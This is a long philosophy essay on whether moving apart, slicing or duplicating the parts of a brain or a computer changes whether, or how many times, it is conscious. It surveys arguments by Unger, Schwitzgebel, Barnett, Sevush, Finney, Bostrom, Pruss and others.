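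To apply the reply to distance, someone could add that the activity must take place in a single brain. If we moved the houses of a village apart a metre at a time, it would eventually be indeterminate whether they still made up one village. The same could happen if we moved the two halves of a brain apart. But it isn't clear why consciousness would depend on whether they still made up one brain. A biological theorist can argue that neurons matter because of their chemistry, but moving them apart doesn't change that. The single-brain requirement would need other support, such as a theory of fields or Unger's reaction to the scattered neurons.

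The second assumption also causes trouble. Suppose that at ten kilometres the halves definitely don't form one brain. Each half is still a compact piece of living brain, and people who have had most of one hemisphere removed can be conscious, so each half might have its own experience. If so, the half that controls speech may claim to have the whole original experience when it has only part of it. A definitely conscious subject would then be wrong about her experience, which is what Mogensen wanted to avoid.

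He could say instead that neither half is conscious, because each is part of a larger pattern that no longer counts as brain activity. But if the surgeons then cut the radio links, each half would have only its own pattern, contained in a single piece of brain. So cutting the links might make the halves conscious. It would be very odd if surgeons could bring consciousness back by stopping the halves from communicating.

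This problem disappears if the surgeons divide the brain into single neurons and spread them out evenly, because no piece is large enough to have a human experience by itself. Mogensen's reply is therefore more promising for Unger's 86 billion containers than for the woman's two halves, but it still needs a reason to think that spreading the neurons out affects consciousness.

The comparison with faint handwriting is hard to apply to distance for a similar reason. Pressing lightly makes the writing worse, but moving neurons apart doesn't make their signals worse. For the comparison to hold, consciousness would have to depend on something other than the signals that deteriorates with distance.

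### The case for borderline consciousness

The third answer also has to overcome the objection that consciousness can't have borderline cases. Unger defended such cases in *Conscious beings in a gradual world* (1988), and Schwitzgebel argues for them by elimination in his 2023 paper. He argues that, among things ranging from electrons and sponges to humans, either all are conscious, none are, a sharp line separates those that are from those that aren't, or some are borderline cases.

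He treats the first two options as extreme, though both have defenders. Some panpsychists hold that every collection of particles is conscious, however scattered, so on their view moving the parts of a brain apart could never make the collection unconscious. He argues against a sharp line by pointing out, as Antony does, that most theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for example, information is conscious when it is available to many processes across the brain, and no exact number of processes seems to be the right threshold.

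Schwitzgebel argues that memory, attention and brain activity don't always change together when people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, and that there seem to be various states in between. This counts against the suggestion that consciousness begins with a sudden reorganisation, like water freezing, in which many properties change together. If consciousness always switched on sharply while everything else changed gradually, it would have surprisingly little to do with how the brain works or what people do.

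Schwitzgebel questions whether consciousness could begin with a tiny amount, like the single penny, by asking which animal would have only that much. Even a lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a small grey dot.

People often reject borderline consciousness because they can't imagine it. When they try, they imagine either a faint experience or nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that their demand is contradictory, because they want to know what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. He compares this to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones, which would fail even if there were plenty of borderline bald people.

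This is a good answer to the complaint about imagination. But Simon's argument is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what a description of a borderline case would have to include and doesn't require us to imagine how the case feels.

But even if borderline consciousness is possible, moving the halves of a brain apart might not produce it. Schwitzgebel mentions features such as how widely information is shared and how well an animal can learn, and none of these changes as the halves move apart. Baldness also has borderline cases, but a man's location has no effect on how bald he is. So Schwitzgebel's argument makes Unger's conclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't support Unger's premise that widely scattered neurons aren't conscious.

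### One mind or 201

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a borderline case that really is spread out. They base it on Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and stays in constant contact by satellite with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. For the sake of argument, they assume that computers can be conscious. The number of minds depends on how the system divides and shares its work:

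- If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it sights and sounds, there is one mind.
- If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200 minds.
- If Aleph and the robots all think, but exchange thin messages that each of them has to interpret, there are 201 minds.
- If the signals are so fast, rich and direct that it hardly matters whether a piece of processing happens in Aleph or in a robot, there is one mind in 201 places.

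The case they call the ancillary mind falls between the last two. Suppose 20 robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen of them judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure or the average, 54 per cent, and send the result back to the robots, who may revise their own judgements. If a robot plans to pick one flower and Aleph plans for it to pick another, the robot follows the plan with the stronger signal. When Aleph checks how a robot sees the flowers, it may be indeterminate whether Aleph is examining part of its own mind or communicating with someone else's.

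Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend this indeterminacy by imagining a gradual change. If we start with 201 separate minds and add connections little by little until there is only one mind, it seems hard to believe that a single small connection would reduce the number from 201 to one.

They also describe a puzzle for anyone who thinks the number of minds must always be definite. Suppose 200 robots share a box of circuits that produces 999,999 of each robot's experiences. Each robot also has one private experience, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. Then the private experiences are switched off. If 200 minds become one, an almost unnoticeable change in experience has removed 199 minds. If there are still 200 minds, they all have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same circuits, and it is hard to say what makes them different minds.

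However, the ancillary mind is indeterminate in a different way from Unger's scattered neurons. Aleph's system definitely contains at least one mind, and only the number is in doubt, whereas it is unclear whether Unger's collection of neurons is conscious at all.

Distance isn't what makes the ancillary mind a borderline case either. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that gaps in space don't matter for counting persons if signals cross them without meaningful delay. If we moved Aleph and the robots into one building and kept the content and timing of their signals the same, the system would still be a borderline case. They would become more like one mind if their connections were richer and more direct, even if they stayed where they were.

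The time signals take to arrive matters, and distance can affect it. A radio signal from an orbit 500 kilometres up takes about two thousandths of a second to reach the ground. But if Aleph were as far away as the Moon and a robot dropped a jar, the robot would have to act before Aleph could send it a plan. The robots would have to do more of their own thinking, and the system would become more like 201 minds. However, we could cause the same delay with Aleph in the next room. We could also remove the delay's effect at the Moon's distance by slowing the whole system and its surroundings by the same factor.

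When the halves of the woman's brain are ten kilometres apart, the links between them are as many and as direct as at the start, and their signals still arrive on time. So if connection is what makes a system one mind, her brain is no closer to being a borderline case than before. To make it a borderline case, the surgeons would have to remove some of the links or delay their signals, and they could do either without moving the halves.

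## Fourth answer: the collection of parts was never the subject

The first three answers are about what happens to a conscious brain when its parts move apart. According to the fourth answer, the woman smelled the rose with the help of her neurons, but she was not the collection of neurons, which never had the experience itself, even inside her skull.

To Barnett, Unger's scattered neurons seem able to support a conscious being but not to be one. To explain why the idea that they could be one seems absurd, he starts with a much simpler case that involves no surgery.

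### A pair of people

There was something it was like to be Descartes, and something it was like to be Hobbes. Barnett asks what it was like to be the pair of them, and the question seems confused. If two people pinch their arms at the same moment, each feels a pinch, but the pair doesn't feel a third one. We seem to know this just by thinking about what a pair is.

According to Barnett, we react this way because our ordinary idea of a conscious being requires it to be simple, meaning not composed of other things. A pair is composed of its two members, so it doesn't qualify. To defend this explanation, he has to rule out other reasons why a pair might seem unable to feel anything.

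Barnett asks us to imagine that every human being is in agony while the human population, as a collection, is in bliss. This seems just as absurd as a conscious pair of people, so the pair's small number of parts doesn't explain the absurdity.

Perhaps a pair of people seems unable to be conscious because each person already is. But it seems no more plausible that a pair of carrots could feel pain, or that a pair of neurons could feel sick, whatever biologists might discover about neurons.

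Barnett then considers how the parts are related. Descartes and Hobbes did not interact as the parts of a brain do, so he imagines shrinking them and putting them in the skull of the mathematician Fermat, where they do the work of his two hemispheres. When somebody pinches Fermat's arm, Descartes identifies the signal and notifies Hobbes, and together they make Fermat's mouth say "Stop that!" Barnett can imagine that Fermat survives this, but not that the pair of philosophers feels the pinch.

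The last suggestion is that a conscious being must be a structure, something that exists only while its parts are arranged in a certain way. A clay bowl is a structure, because spreading its atoms across the universe would destroy the bowl but not the collection of atoms. If the woman were a structure of neurons, distance could matter, because scattering the neurons might destroy her even though every one survived. Barnett responds by imagining Descartes and Hobbes arranging themselves into a throne for Queen Christina. The throne is a structure, since it stops existing when they stand up, but it seems no more capable of experience than the pair of men.

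A brain differs from a pair of people in all of these ways at once, so the combination might be what matters. Barnett changes one feature at a time. He moves from two people to billions, has them interact like neurons, and imagines them replacing a brain's neurons one by one to form a brain-like structure. Then he turns to Unger's scattered neurons, which are parts of the right kind. At every stage, he finds it absurd that the whole could be conscious.

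One weakness of this method is that different pairs might fail to be conscious for different reasons. Two carrots have no nerves, and two people already have separate minds. Barnett replies in *You are Simple* that if someone tells you only that he is thinking of two objects, *a* and *b*, you can already be sure that the pair isn't conscious. But if *a* and *b* turn out to be the left and right hemispheres of a living brain, many materialists would say that the two together are conscious, or at least form something that is, so they won't accept that we can rule out every pair before learning what its members are.

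### How an ordinary body looks

People often call human bodies conscious, and bodies have parts, which seems to count against Barnett's claim about our ordinary idea of a conscious being. He answers that we normally mean only that the body belongs to a conscious being. We can easily imagine waking up having swapped bodies with Paul McCartney, but we can't make sense of a desk swapping bodies with a chair. So we don't ordinarily think of a person as the same thing as her body.

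People also easily forget that a body has parts, because it looks like one solid object. Barnett imagines a series of magic goggles that make the parts visible. The first pair shows the separate cells of Unger's skin, the next shows atoms with wide spaces between them, and the last shows particles scattered like stars. Unger's body is intact and working normally, but through the last pair, Barnett finds the idea that this system could be conscious as absurd as the idea that a galaxy could be.

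Unger explained his reaction to the scattered neurons by saying that radio transceivers gradually take over the neurons' work. Barnett uses the goggles to test this explanation, and they produce the same reaction without any transceivers. He concludes that the surgery only makes it harder to ignore that the brain always had parts. When someone enlarges a newspaper photograph, the dots of ink gradually become obvious, but they were there all along. Similarly, our reluctance to call Unger's neurons conscious can grow gradually without any change in whether they are conscious.

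### Does this explain the effect of distance?

Barnett's explanation fits our doubts about cutting the brain better than our doubts about moving the pieces apart. Each round of halving doubles the number of pieces, so the parts become steadily harder to ignore. When the surgeons only move the halves of the woman's brain apart, there are two pieces throughout. The halves look like one brain when they are side by side and like two objects once they are a metre apart, but they don't look any more like two objects at ten kilometres than at one kilometre. So if Barnett is right, our doubts should grow quickly over the first metre and then level off. Anyone who finds ten kilometres much harder to accept than one kilometre must be reacting to something else as well, perhaps the difficulty of picturing both halves in a single scene.

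We can also reverse the goggles example. Suppose each of Unger's containers has a lamp on it, and the containers fill a cube 7,000 kilometres wide. From as far away as the Moon, the cube would look like a solid glowing block, about twice as wide as the full Moon looks from Earth. If we find it easier to believe that this block is conscious than that billions of separate containers together are, our reaction depends partly on how we picture the system, since the containers are equally far apart in both descriptions.

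But the goggles are a flawed test because they reveal gaps as well as parts. Someone who thinks a conscious being can't have gaps in it would also be troubled by a body that looks like a night sky. Madden defends an explanation of this kind, based on topological integration, in *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject* (2012). He offers it as a rival to Barnett's explanation, since something can be in one piece without being simple.

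Madden's requirement would explain why an intact body seems a better candidate for consciousness than either a pair of people or a set of scattered neurons. It is less able to explain the common judgment about conjoined twins, who are in one piece. Most people would say that there are two subjects, and would find it odd to add a third made up of both twins. Mills defends Barnett on this issue, arguing that topological integration can't explain why pairs of people are not conscious.

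Chomanski (2019) looks for evidence in bodily illusions. In the rubber-hand illusion, someone watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand while her own hidden hand receives the same strokes. She may begin to feel that the rubber hand is hers. In bilocation illusions, people feel as if they are in two places at once. Chomanski thinks the results provisionally favour Barnett. They may count against Madden because people who can feel that a detached hand belongs to them might not think they have to be in one piece. But feeling that a hand is one's own is different from feeling that it is part of the thing that has one's experiences.

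The two explanations have similar consequences for the separation argument, because Madden's requirement is about whether there are gaps, not how large they are. If either is right, our reaction to a scattered brain isn't a reaction to distance itself.

### What a dualist can conclude

Someone who trusts the reaction can conclude that conscious beings are simple. In that case the woman isn't her brain, and she may not be physical at all. Many dualists hold that a person is a non-physical thing whose experiences depend on her brain through laws of nature. Barnett says such laws would be no more mysterious than other fundamental laws, which also have no further explanation.

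A dualist of this kind will reject the first premise of the separation argument, that the system of parts is conscious in its original position. But she can replace it with the premise that the system supports a conscious subject. She can revise the tolerance premise to match, so that adding one centimetre of separation never breaks the link between a subject and the parts that support it.

The dualist still has to choose between versions of the first three answers. If the laws depend only on the pattern of signals, the link survives any distance at which the signals still work. If they also depend on how close the neurons are, the link might break at an exact distance or weaken gradually. The dualist does avoid one difficulty, because the subject has no parts to separate or to lose one at a time, though its experiences might still become fainter.

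A simple subject could also be physical. Barnett points out that simplicity alone would allow a conscious being to be a single electron, though he admits this is unlikely. If the woman were an electron in the left half of her brain, she would go wherever the surgeons took that half. She would be in one building and receive signals from the other, much as Dennett's brain in Houston receives signals from his distant body.

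Another argument for denying that the brain is the subject is that too many similar objects would also be subjects. In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter argues that if physicalism is true, you share your chair with many other conscious beings, possibly including your brain and your brain minus one neuron. Cutter concludes that physicalism is false because you are the only conscious being there. A brain with 86 billion neurons contains 86 billion objects that each leave out just one neuron. Scattering the neurons doesn't change that number, so the argument applies equally to compact and scattered brains.

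A physicalist might answer with a rule like Putnam's, that nothing conscious can be part of a larger conscious thing, so only one of these overlapping objects is conscious. The same rule would explain why a pair of people isn't conscious, without requiring that people have no parts.

### What a materialist can conclude

Many materialists think a person is her brain or her body. On that view, conscious beings can have parts, so our ordinary idea of them is wrong if it requires them to have no parts. Barnett argues that these materialists should then give no weight to any reaction that comes from this requirement, including the reaction to the scattered neurons.

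Block admitted that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. But he set aside the doubt about brains, because we know that we have brains and have experiences, and kept the doubt about little men. Barnett objects that if both doubts come from one general belief, evidence against that belief undermines both. The doubt about little men would then give us no reason to think that the group lacks experiences.

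The same objection applies to Unger, who assumes that his compact brain is conscious and uses his reaction to the scattered neurons as evidence that they are not. If that reaction comes from the belief that conscious things have no parts, his argument for vagueness fails. He has already rejected the belief by assuming that the compact brain is conscious. If he accepted it, he would have to say that the compact neurons weren't conscious either, so separating them would not be an example of consciousness becoming vague.

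This is a strong objection if Barnett has found the only source of the reaction. It removes the most common reason for thinking that scattered neurons aren't conscious, though it doesn't show that they are. Someone could still have an independent reason to think that distance matters, such as a theory on which consciousness depends on a field.

In the 2008 paper, Barnett claims only that our ordinary idea of a conscious being requires simplicity. In *You are Simple*, he argues that conscious beings really must be simple, though he doesn't expect to persuade a confident materialist. There he changes Unger's case by giving each neuron a human understudy who learns to send the same radio signals. On Mondays the neurons rest and the understudies take over. Barnett thinks it is absurd that you could be this system on a Monday, and just as absurd on any other day.

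Materialists usually reply that we are our brains, because that best explains why mental states and brain states go together so reliably. Barnett asks them to suppose that everyone's head turned out to be full of little men, whose activities matched our mental states just as closely. He doubts that we would then believe we were groups of little men, so he doubts that the match between mental states and brain states shows we are brains. But a materialist could say that this discovery would be very good evidence that groups of little men can be conscious, however strange that seemed. She would then have no reason to rule out consciousness in scattered neurons just because it seems strange.

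### A mind in every neuron

Someone can deny that the whole brain is the subject without believing in a subject that has no parts. Sevush (2005), in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, proposes that each neuron is separately conscious. He suggests that most neurons have only simple experiences, but that many individual cells in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, each have the whole rich experience that we normally attribute to a person.

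On this theory, a cell's experience depends on the pattern of electrical activity in part of its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. Sevush argues that one cell can hold enough detail for an experience. A neuron of this kind has 20,000 to 40,000 synapses. If only 40 of them took part in an experience, and each was either on or off, there would be about a trillion (2^40) possible patterns. Many cells receive similar patterns at once, so they have similar experiences, and together they control what the person says. Sevush thinks her speech comes from a "chorus of minds", even though it seems to come from one.

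According to the theory, sight and smell belong to one experience because signals about both arrive at the same cell. Sevush presents this as a hypothesis. Researchers had found cells in this area that respond to combinations of sight, sound and touch, but nobody had shown that any cell receives every kind of information in a person's experience.

Sevush doesn't discuss scattered brains, but his theory has clear consequences for them. If the radio links deliver every impulse to the same synapses as before, the activity in each cell's dendrites stays the same, and so does the cell's experience. Many cells in the left half of the woman's brain each experience the smell of the rose, and none of these experiences extends across town. Even when each of Unger's neurons is in its own container, no mind is divided. So distance makes no difference, as on the first answer, but here the reason is that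 no experience depends on anything larger than a cell.

But how the links work would matter a great deal. Suppose the surgeons bypassed the dendrites and made each neuron fire by stimulating its cell body at the right moments. Every neuron would send out the same impulses and the woman would still say "A rose", but the dendritic patterns that make up the experience would be missing. They would be missing whether the neurons were a millimetre or many miles apart.

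Someone who thinks individual neurons are conscious could also think that their minds combine into a larger one. *Combining Minds* examines the idea that consciousness in a thing's parts explains consciousness in the whole, and notes that anyone who accepts it has to account for galaxies and groups of people, which appear not to be conscious even though they would have conscious parts. If brains differ from these cases because neurons exchange signals in the right way, the minds of neurons linked by radio could still combine.

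Sevush's theory also faces an objection, which he takes from William James, that a cell is made of molecules just as a brain is made of cells. A single neuron may seem a better candidate for consciousness than a pair of neurons only because, as Barnett says, we easily forget that it has parts. Sevush tentatively replies that experience might belong to indivisible quantum events inside the dendrites, an idea he calls highly speculative. Unless experience belongs to something indivisible, the separation argument applies again inside the cell. The main dendrite of one of these neurons is more than a millimetre long, so very skilled surgeons could cut it into sections, connect the sections with artificial links and move them apart.

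## Whether rearranging parts can create a mind from nothing

Suppose Unger is right that his neurons form a conscious mind inside his skull but not when they are miles apart. If surgeons slowly brought the scattered neurons back together, a mind would appear at some point. Yet each neuron would go on receiving the same impulses and firing at the same moments, so the mind would seem to come from nothing.

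Behind the puzzle are four claims that cannot all be true:

1. The parts are not conscious when they are scattered.
2. The same parts are conscious when they are close together.
3. Bringing them together doesn't change what any part does.
4. A mind can't begin to exist unless some part starts doing something different.

The last claim allows minds to begin in the ordinary way. When a patient wakes from an anaesthetic, her neurons start firing in new patterns. It rules out only a mind that begins while every part carries on exactly as before. (A dualist can again replace "are conscious" with "support a conscious subject".)

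### What stones gain by forming an arch

Rearranging things often creates something new. A pile of wedge-shaped stones can't hold up a road, but the same stones can once a mason builds them into an arch. The arch works because each stone presses on the stones beside it, and these forces carry the weight of the road to the ground. The stones press on one another only when they touch. So the third claim is false of arches, since putting the stones together changes the forces between them.

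The arch would be more like the scattered brain if engineers put each stone in a different field, between machines that pressed on it exactly as its neighbours would. Radio links would keep the forces matched, so if one stone shifted, the machines around the others would respond. Every stone would be under the same stress as in the arch, but nobody could cross a river on them. Bringing the stones back together would make a bridge again without changing the forces on any of them.

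A claim like the fourth is false of bridges. Moving parts can create a bridge, because whether something is a bridge depends partly on where its parts are. The fourth claim is plausible for minds only if consciousness depends on what the parts do and not on where they are.

Functionalists think the signals between a brain's parts settle whether it is conscious. They conclude that moving the parts together without changing the signals can't create a mind, so if the compact brain is conscious, the scattered one already was. But this defense of the fourth claim relies on functionalism, so the feeling that a mind can't come from nothing gives them little independent support. Unger could answer that a conscious brain is more like a bridge, whose parts have to be in the right places. He would then have to explain why the position of the parts matters. It matters for a bridge because a bridge has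 to reach the other bank, but nobody has found a similar reason for consciousness.

A field theorist rejects the third claim instead. As the neurons come together, their electromagnetic fields combine, so something physical changes even if every impulse stays the same. On this view the brain is like an ordinary arch, and its mind doesn't come from nothing.

### A computer with a divider down the middle

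Separating parts can also seem to create an extra mind. This puzzle requires a system whose halves do the same work and could each function alone, unlike the puzzle about the woman's brain, whose halves do different work and depend on each other.

In the mailing-list post *Is an exact duplicate “me”?* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney described such a system. He imagined an upload, a person whose mind runs as a computer program, on a computer whose wires are twice as thick as they need to be and whose transistors are twice the normal size. Engineers could shave away half of every component without changing the computer's logic.

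Suppose a divider runs down the middle of every component, and an operator can switch it between conducting and insulating. There is one thick computer when the divider conducts, and two thin computers side by side, running the same program in step, when it insulates. The current on each side is the same in both settings, so no electron needs to cross the divider.

Four days later, Finney asked whether the switch changes the number of people. If it does, one person can become two without any electron changing its path. He also asked whether one person could gradually become two if the operator could vary the insulation smoothly.

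Newstrom (1998), in *Is the original alive?*, replied that the switch does turn one individual into two, and compared this to a cell dividing. He thought the two would soon become different people because, for example, they would have to take turns using a shared printer. That may be true of real computers, but Finney had stipulated that the two sides stay in step. Newstrom added that if no electron ever crossed the divider, somebody must have already divided the circuits.

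Newstrom also agreed that thinning the components of the undivided computer would kill nobody. Finney had asked whether the divider's setting affects whether it is all right to cut away the left half of every wire. Newstrom's view seems to have the awkward implication that cutting it away is harmless while the divider conducts but kills somebody while it insulates.

Finney suspected that there is no definite number of circuits in a computer. In November he imagined 100 computers running the same conscious program in step, with adjustable resistances in the wires between them. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that the program's consciousness would split at some exact resistance. He concluded that there was only one consciousness, however good the insulation, and that it would not feel it if someone shut down 50 of the computers.

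The two sides of the divider touch throughout, so this argument is about the number of minds, not distance. But if Finney is right that unconnected computers can share one consciousness, they should also be able to do so when they are on different continents.

### Slicing a computer made of water pipes

*The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a computer that uses water instead of electricity. A stream of water in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe stands for 0. In an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, two streams collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single stream flows past it into a drain. Swapping the output and the drain produces an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Feeding an AND gate's output into an XOR gate whose other input is always 1 makes a NAND gate,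 which outputs 1 unless both of its inputs are 1. With enough NAND gates and memory, the computer can carry out any computation.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are challenging computational functionalism, on which a large enough water computer could be conscious.

The pipes and gates have the same shape from front to back, so a thin sheet can slide in along the direction of flow and split every stream into a front layer and a back layer. Pressing a button slides the sheet into every pipe and gate at once, turning one computer into two that each perform the original computation. No fluid passes between the layers until the button is pressed again, which merges them. The sheet is part of the machine from the start, so slicing adds no matter.

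Suppose an AND gate has both inputs on, each carrying two litres of water per second, so it outputs 1. After the sheet divides the gate into two layers, each layer gets one litre per second from each input. That is still a stream, so each layer outputs 1. Both layers are doing the same thing, so there is still one computation if we count types, but there are two if we count separate physical instances. If somebody then blocks one of the front layer's inputs, the front layer outputs 0 while the back layer still outputs 1, and there are two computations by either method.

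| State of the gate | Types of computation | Separate instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole, both inputs on | 1 | 1 |
| One sheet, both inputs on in both layers | 1 | 2 |
| Three sheets, both inputs on in all four layers | 1 | 4 |
| One sheet, one input off in the front layer only | 2 | 2 |

A single gate is too simple to be conscious, but the same two methods apply to a whole computer. If each instance has its own mind, the operator can create minds just by sliding in sheets. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". Ten rounds of slicing would turn one mind into 1,024 without any extra water. The number of rounds is limited only by how thin a stream can be and still flow properly.

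Counting types avoids this as long as the layers match. But suppose the operator makes a tiny change to the computation in one layer. If the slightest difference creates a second mind, the operator can multiply minds by altering the layers slightly instead of slicing them. If a second mind appears only when the difference reaches some threshold, the operator can create one by making a change that large. Otherwise, the second mind appears gradually, which makes the boundary between the two minds ambiguous. It would also be hard to say which layer was adding the extra fraction of a mind, since each differs from the other by the same amount.

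Counting types can also have strange moral results. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine three people who are suffering in slightly different ways. If somebody made their mental states identical, they would count as only one sufferer, and on some ethical views this might be worth doing even if one of the three had to suffer more.

A theorist could accept that minds multiply. Some people will object that the total amount of experience should depend on the amount of matter producing it, but many things don't follow this rule. For example, a stick of seaside rock has a word running through its length, so cutting it in half produces two copies of the word without any more sugar. A functionalist can say that minds multiply in the same way because they also depend on a pattern.

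For anyone who finds this unacceptable, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe three features that could help a physical theory of consciousness:

- It could measure how conscious a system is by a physical quantity, such as the energy in a field. Slicing would divide this quantity, so neither half would be a full copy of the original.
- It could explain physically why an experience is unified and has limits. A field that met this condition might have no spare dimension along which anyone could slice it into two copies.
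- It could explain why evolution made use of consciousness. They consider this helpful but not essential.

A drawback of the first feature is that, if consciousness depends on the amount of energy, a computer with wide pipes is more conscious than one with narrow pipes that performs the same computation. Likewise, shaving down the wires in Finney's computer would reduce the upload's consciousness, even though the upload would still say that nothing had changed.

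Slicing raises a problem about how many minds there are, and distance matters at only one point in the argument. Someone who counts minds by type might say that the two layers share a mind because they are adjacent. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that engineers could move the separated layers any distance apart while both continued the same computation.

### When does the second mind appear?

Bostrom counts instances. He argues that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain creates more pain, which is a strong reason not to do it. Anyone who counts types has to deny that the copy adds pain. This is especially hard to accept if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, because every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so on the type view nobody could ever cause additional pain. Whether your brain produced an experience at 10:34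 tonight might also depend on whether a brain in a distant galaxy had ever been in the same state.

He then asks when the second mind appears, assuming for simplicity that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He divides a wire in four steps:

1. Current flows along an ordinary copper wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
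3. Someone inserts a thin insulating sheet where the imaginary plane was.
4. Someone separates the two halves of the wire and moves them far apart.

If engineers do the same to every part of the computer, they end up with two computers. Imagining the plane changes nothing, and the last step only moves apart two systems that already work independently, so Bostrom concludes that the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in.

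Before the insulation was added, current would have flowed through the lower half of the wire if something had blocked the upper half. Afterwards, each half can respond only to its own inputs. This is also an answer to Newstrom's claim that a circuit must already be divided if no electron crosses the middle, because without the insulation the electrons could still have crossed.

This argument bears more directly on distance than any other argument about counting minds. On Bostrom's view, the number of minds depends on whether one half could affect the other, and the large gap in the last step does not change that number. Someone who thinks distance matters need not accept this, since Bostrom assumes that the computation is enough for consciousness.

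Engineers could also add the insulation gradually. If they insulate one component at a time and the two paths rejoin after each component, no second mind appears, because a single logic gate does too little to produce an experience. Once a large enough stretch of circuit has a separate duplicate for long enough, that duplicate starts to produce fragments of a second stream of experience. Each fragment is complete, and the fragments become larger and more numerous as the engineers add insulation.

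An insulator that leaks at random produces a stranger result, which is easier to see in a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. A program with 1,000 steps would then run without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. On an error-free run, the computer goes through the same states as a reliable one. Bostrom asks whether that run produces the same experience.

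Bostrom considers a computer with unreliable gates, running a program that would produce a conscious experience if the gates were perfectly reliable. If their outputs were completely random, the computer would only be imitating the program by chance. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience stops at some exact level of reliability, and it can't disappear piece by piece, since every gate is equally unreliable. He therefore accepts fractional quantities of experience, such as 0.85 of a stream. Schwitzgebel and Nelson have never seen a well-developed argument against such fractions, but they point out that it isn't obvious why the right number would be 0.8 and not some other fraction. Bostrom says only that the quantity would vary smoothly with reliability.

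Distance could affect this quantity indirectly. If long radio links fail more often than short ones, a scattered brain that happened to lose no signals might have slightly less experience than a compact one. But if engineers made the short links equally unreliable, the compact brain's experience would be reduced by the same amount.

### Two minds or three?

Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalists can't count minds correctly even when nobody slices anything. Suppose the universe contains only one mind, A, and somebody makes a duplicate of it, called A*, too far away for either to affect the other's thinking. Most people would say that there are now two minds. According to Pruss, a functionalist has to say that there are three:

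1. Pair each part of A with the matching part of A*, and treat each pair as a single part of a larger system.
2. Say that a pair is in a certain state when both of its members are in that state, and that it is broken if they ever differ.
3. A and A* always match, so the pairs go through the same states as the parts of A, according to the same rules.
4. The larger system therefore has the functional organisation of a mind, and it is a third mind.

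This conclusion is harder to resist if distance makes no difference, because a functionalist then can't reject the third mind for having scattered parts. Requiring each part to be in one piece wouldn't help either. Pruss could connect the members of each pair with silk thread, which surely wouldn't create a mind. He also notes that a genuine component might have pieces that work together by radio.

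A functionalist can object that the two members of a pair have no effect on each other. Pruss replies that each still matters to the pair, because changing one alone would break it. This isn't convincing. If one member changed, nothing would happen to the other, and the pair would be "broken" only in the way a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies at sea. Functional organisation requires the parts to cause changes in one another.

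Pruss therefore adds a watcher who will blow up both A and A* if he sees a difference between them. He never sees one, so he never acts. It would be very odd if a third mind existed because he was watching and disappeared when he fell asleep. But a functionalist who agrees with Bostrom already accepts that mere possibilities can affect the number of minds, since no current crossed the middle of the wire even before the insulation went in.

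Pruss also argues by small steps. He starts with an electronic mind and adds a duplicate of every chip and wire, painting one of each pair red and the other blue. Solder joins red to blue wherever a chip meets its wires. He then cuts through the solder one junction at a time until each part connects only to parts of its own color, except where the system meets the outside world. If no single cut stops the whole system from being a mind, it is still a mind at the end, when the red and blue systems also seem to be minds. Someone who says that one mind has become two would have to say how many cuts this took.

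Pruss thinks appealing to vagueness doesn't help. If the mind is thinking about general relativity, he says, the extra mind must either have the same sophisticated thoughts or not think at all. Bostrom's fragments suggest that the red and blue systems could instead have separate copies of some experiences before they have separate copies of all of them.

The argument also requires the chips to behave deterministically, since random behaviour would put the members of a pair into different states. A functionalist could avoid the conclusion by claiming that every physical mind depends on chance, but Pruss sees no good reason to believe this. Pruss's argument, like Cutter's about the many overlapping subjects in one chair, is about which collections of things count as minds, and it would work just as well if A and A* were in the same room.

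### Tiny physical changes and tiny mental changes

Many of these arguments depend on the idea that a tiny physical change can't make a huge difference to a mind. The online essay *Mind is uncountable* calls this "mind-body continuity". More precisely, for any amount of mental change, however small, there is some amount of physical change too small to produce it.

Continuity is weaker than the tolerance premise because it allows small losses to add up. If a smell of strength 10 faded evenly to nothing over ten kilometres, each centimetre would remove only one hundred-thousandth of a unit. So continuity counts against a threshold at which a vivid experience suddenly disappears, but it doesn't show that distance makes no difference.

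Continuity also constrains the number of minds, because a quantity that changes smoothly can't get from one to two without passing through the values in between. If the operator of Finney's computer varies the insulation smoothly, then either the number of minds never changes or it isn't always a whole number. Finney chose the first option, and Bostrom's fractions are a version of the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also allow the number to be indeterminate. They add that insisting on definite whole numbers is a bold claim, because it implies that no two minds could be joined gradually through an in-between state.

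In the essay's own example, a surgeon operates on a person who is awake, cutting the fibres between the halves of her brain one at a time, without replacing them, until there are two separate experiences. By continuity, cutting any single fibre cannot have turned one experience into two. In a discussion of *Mind is uncountable*, one reader objected that a tiny push can send a ball balanced on a hilltop far to the left or far to the right. Another pointed out that a tiny change can determine whether a neuron fires, and one impulse can have large effects. The essayist conceded that a sudden mental change might accompany a sudden change in the brain, and suggested that brain imaging could detect it.

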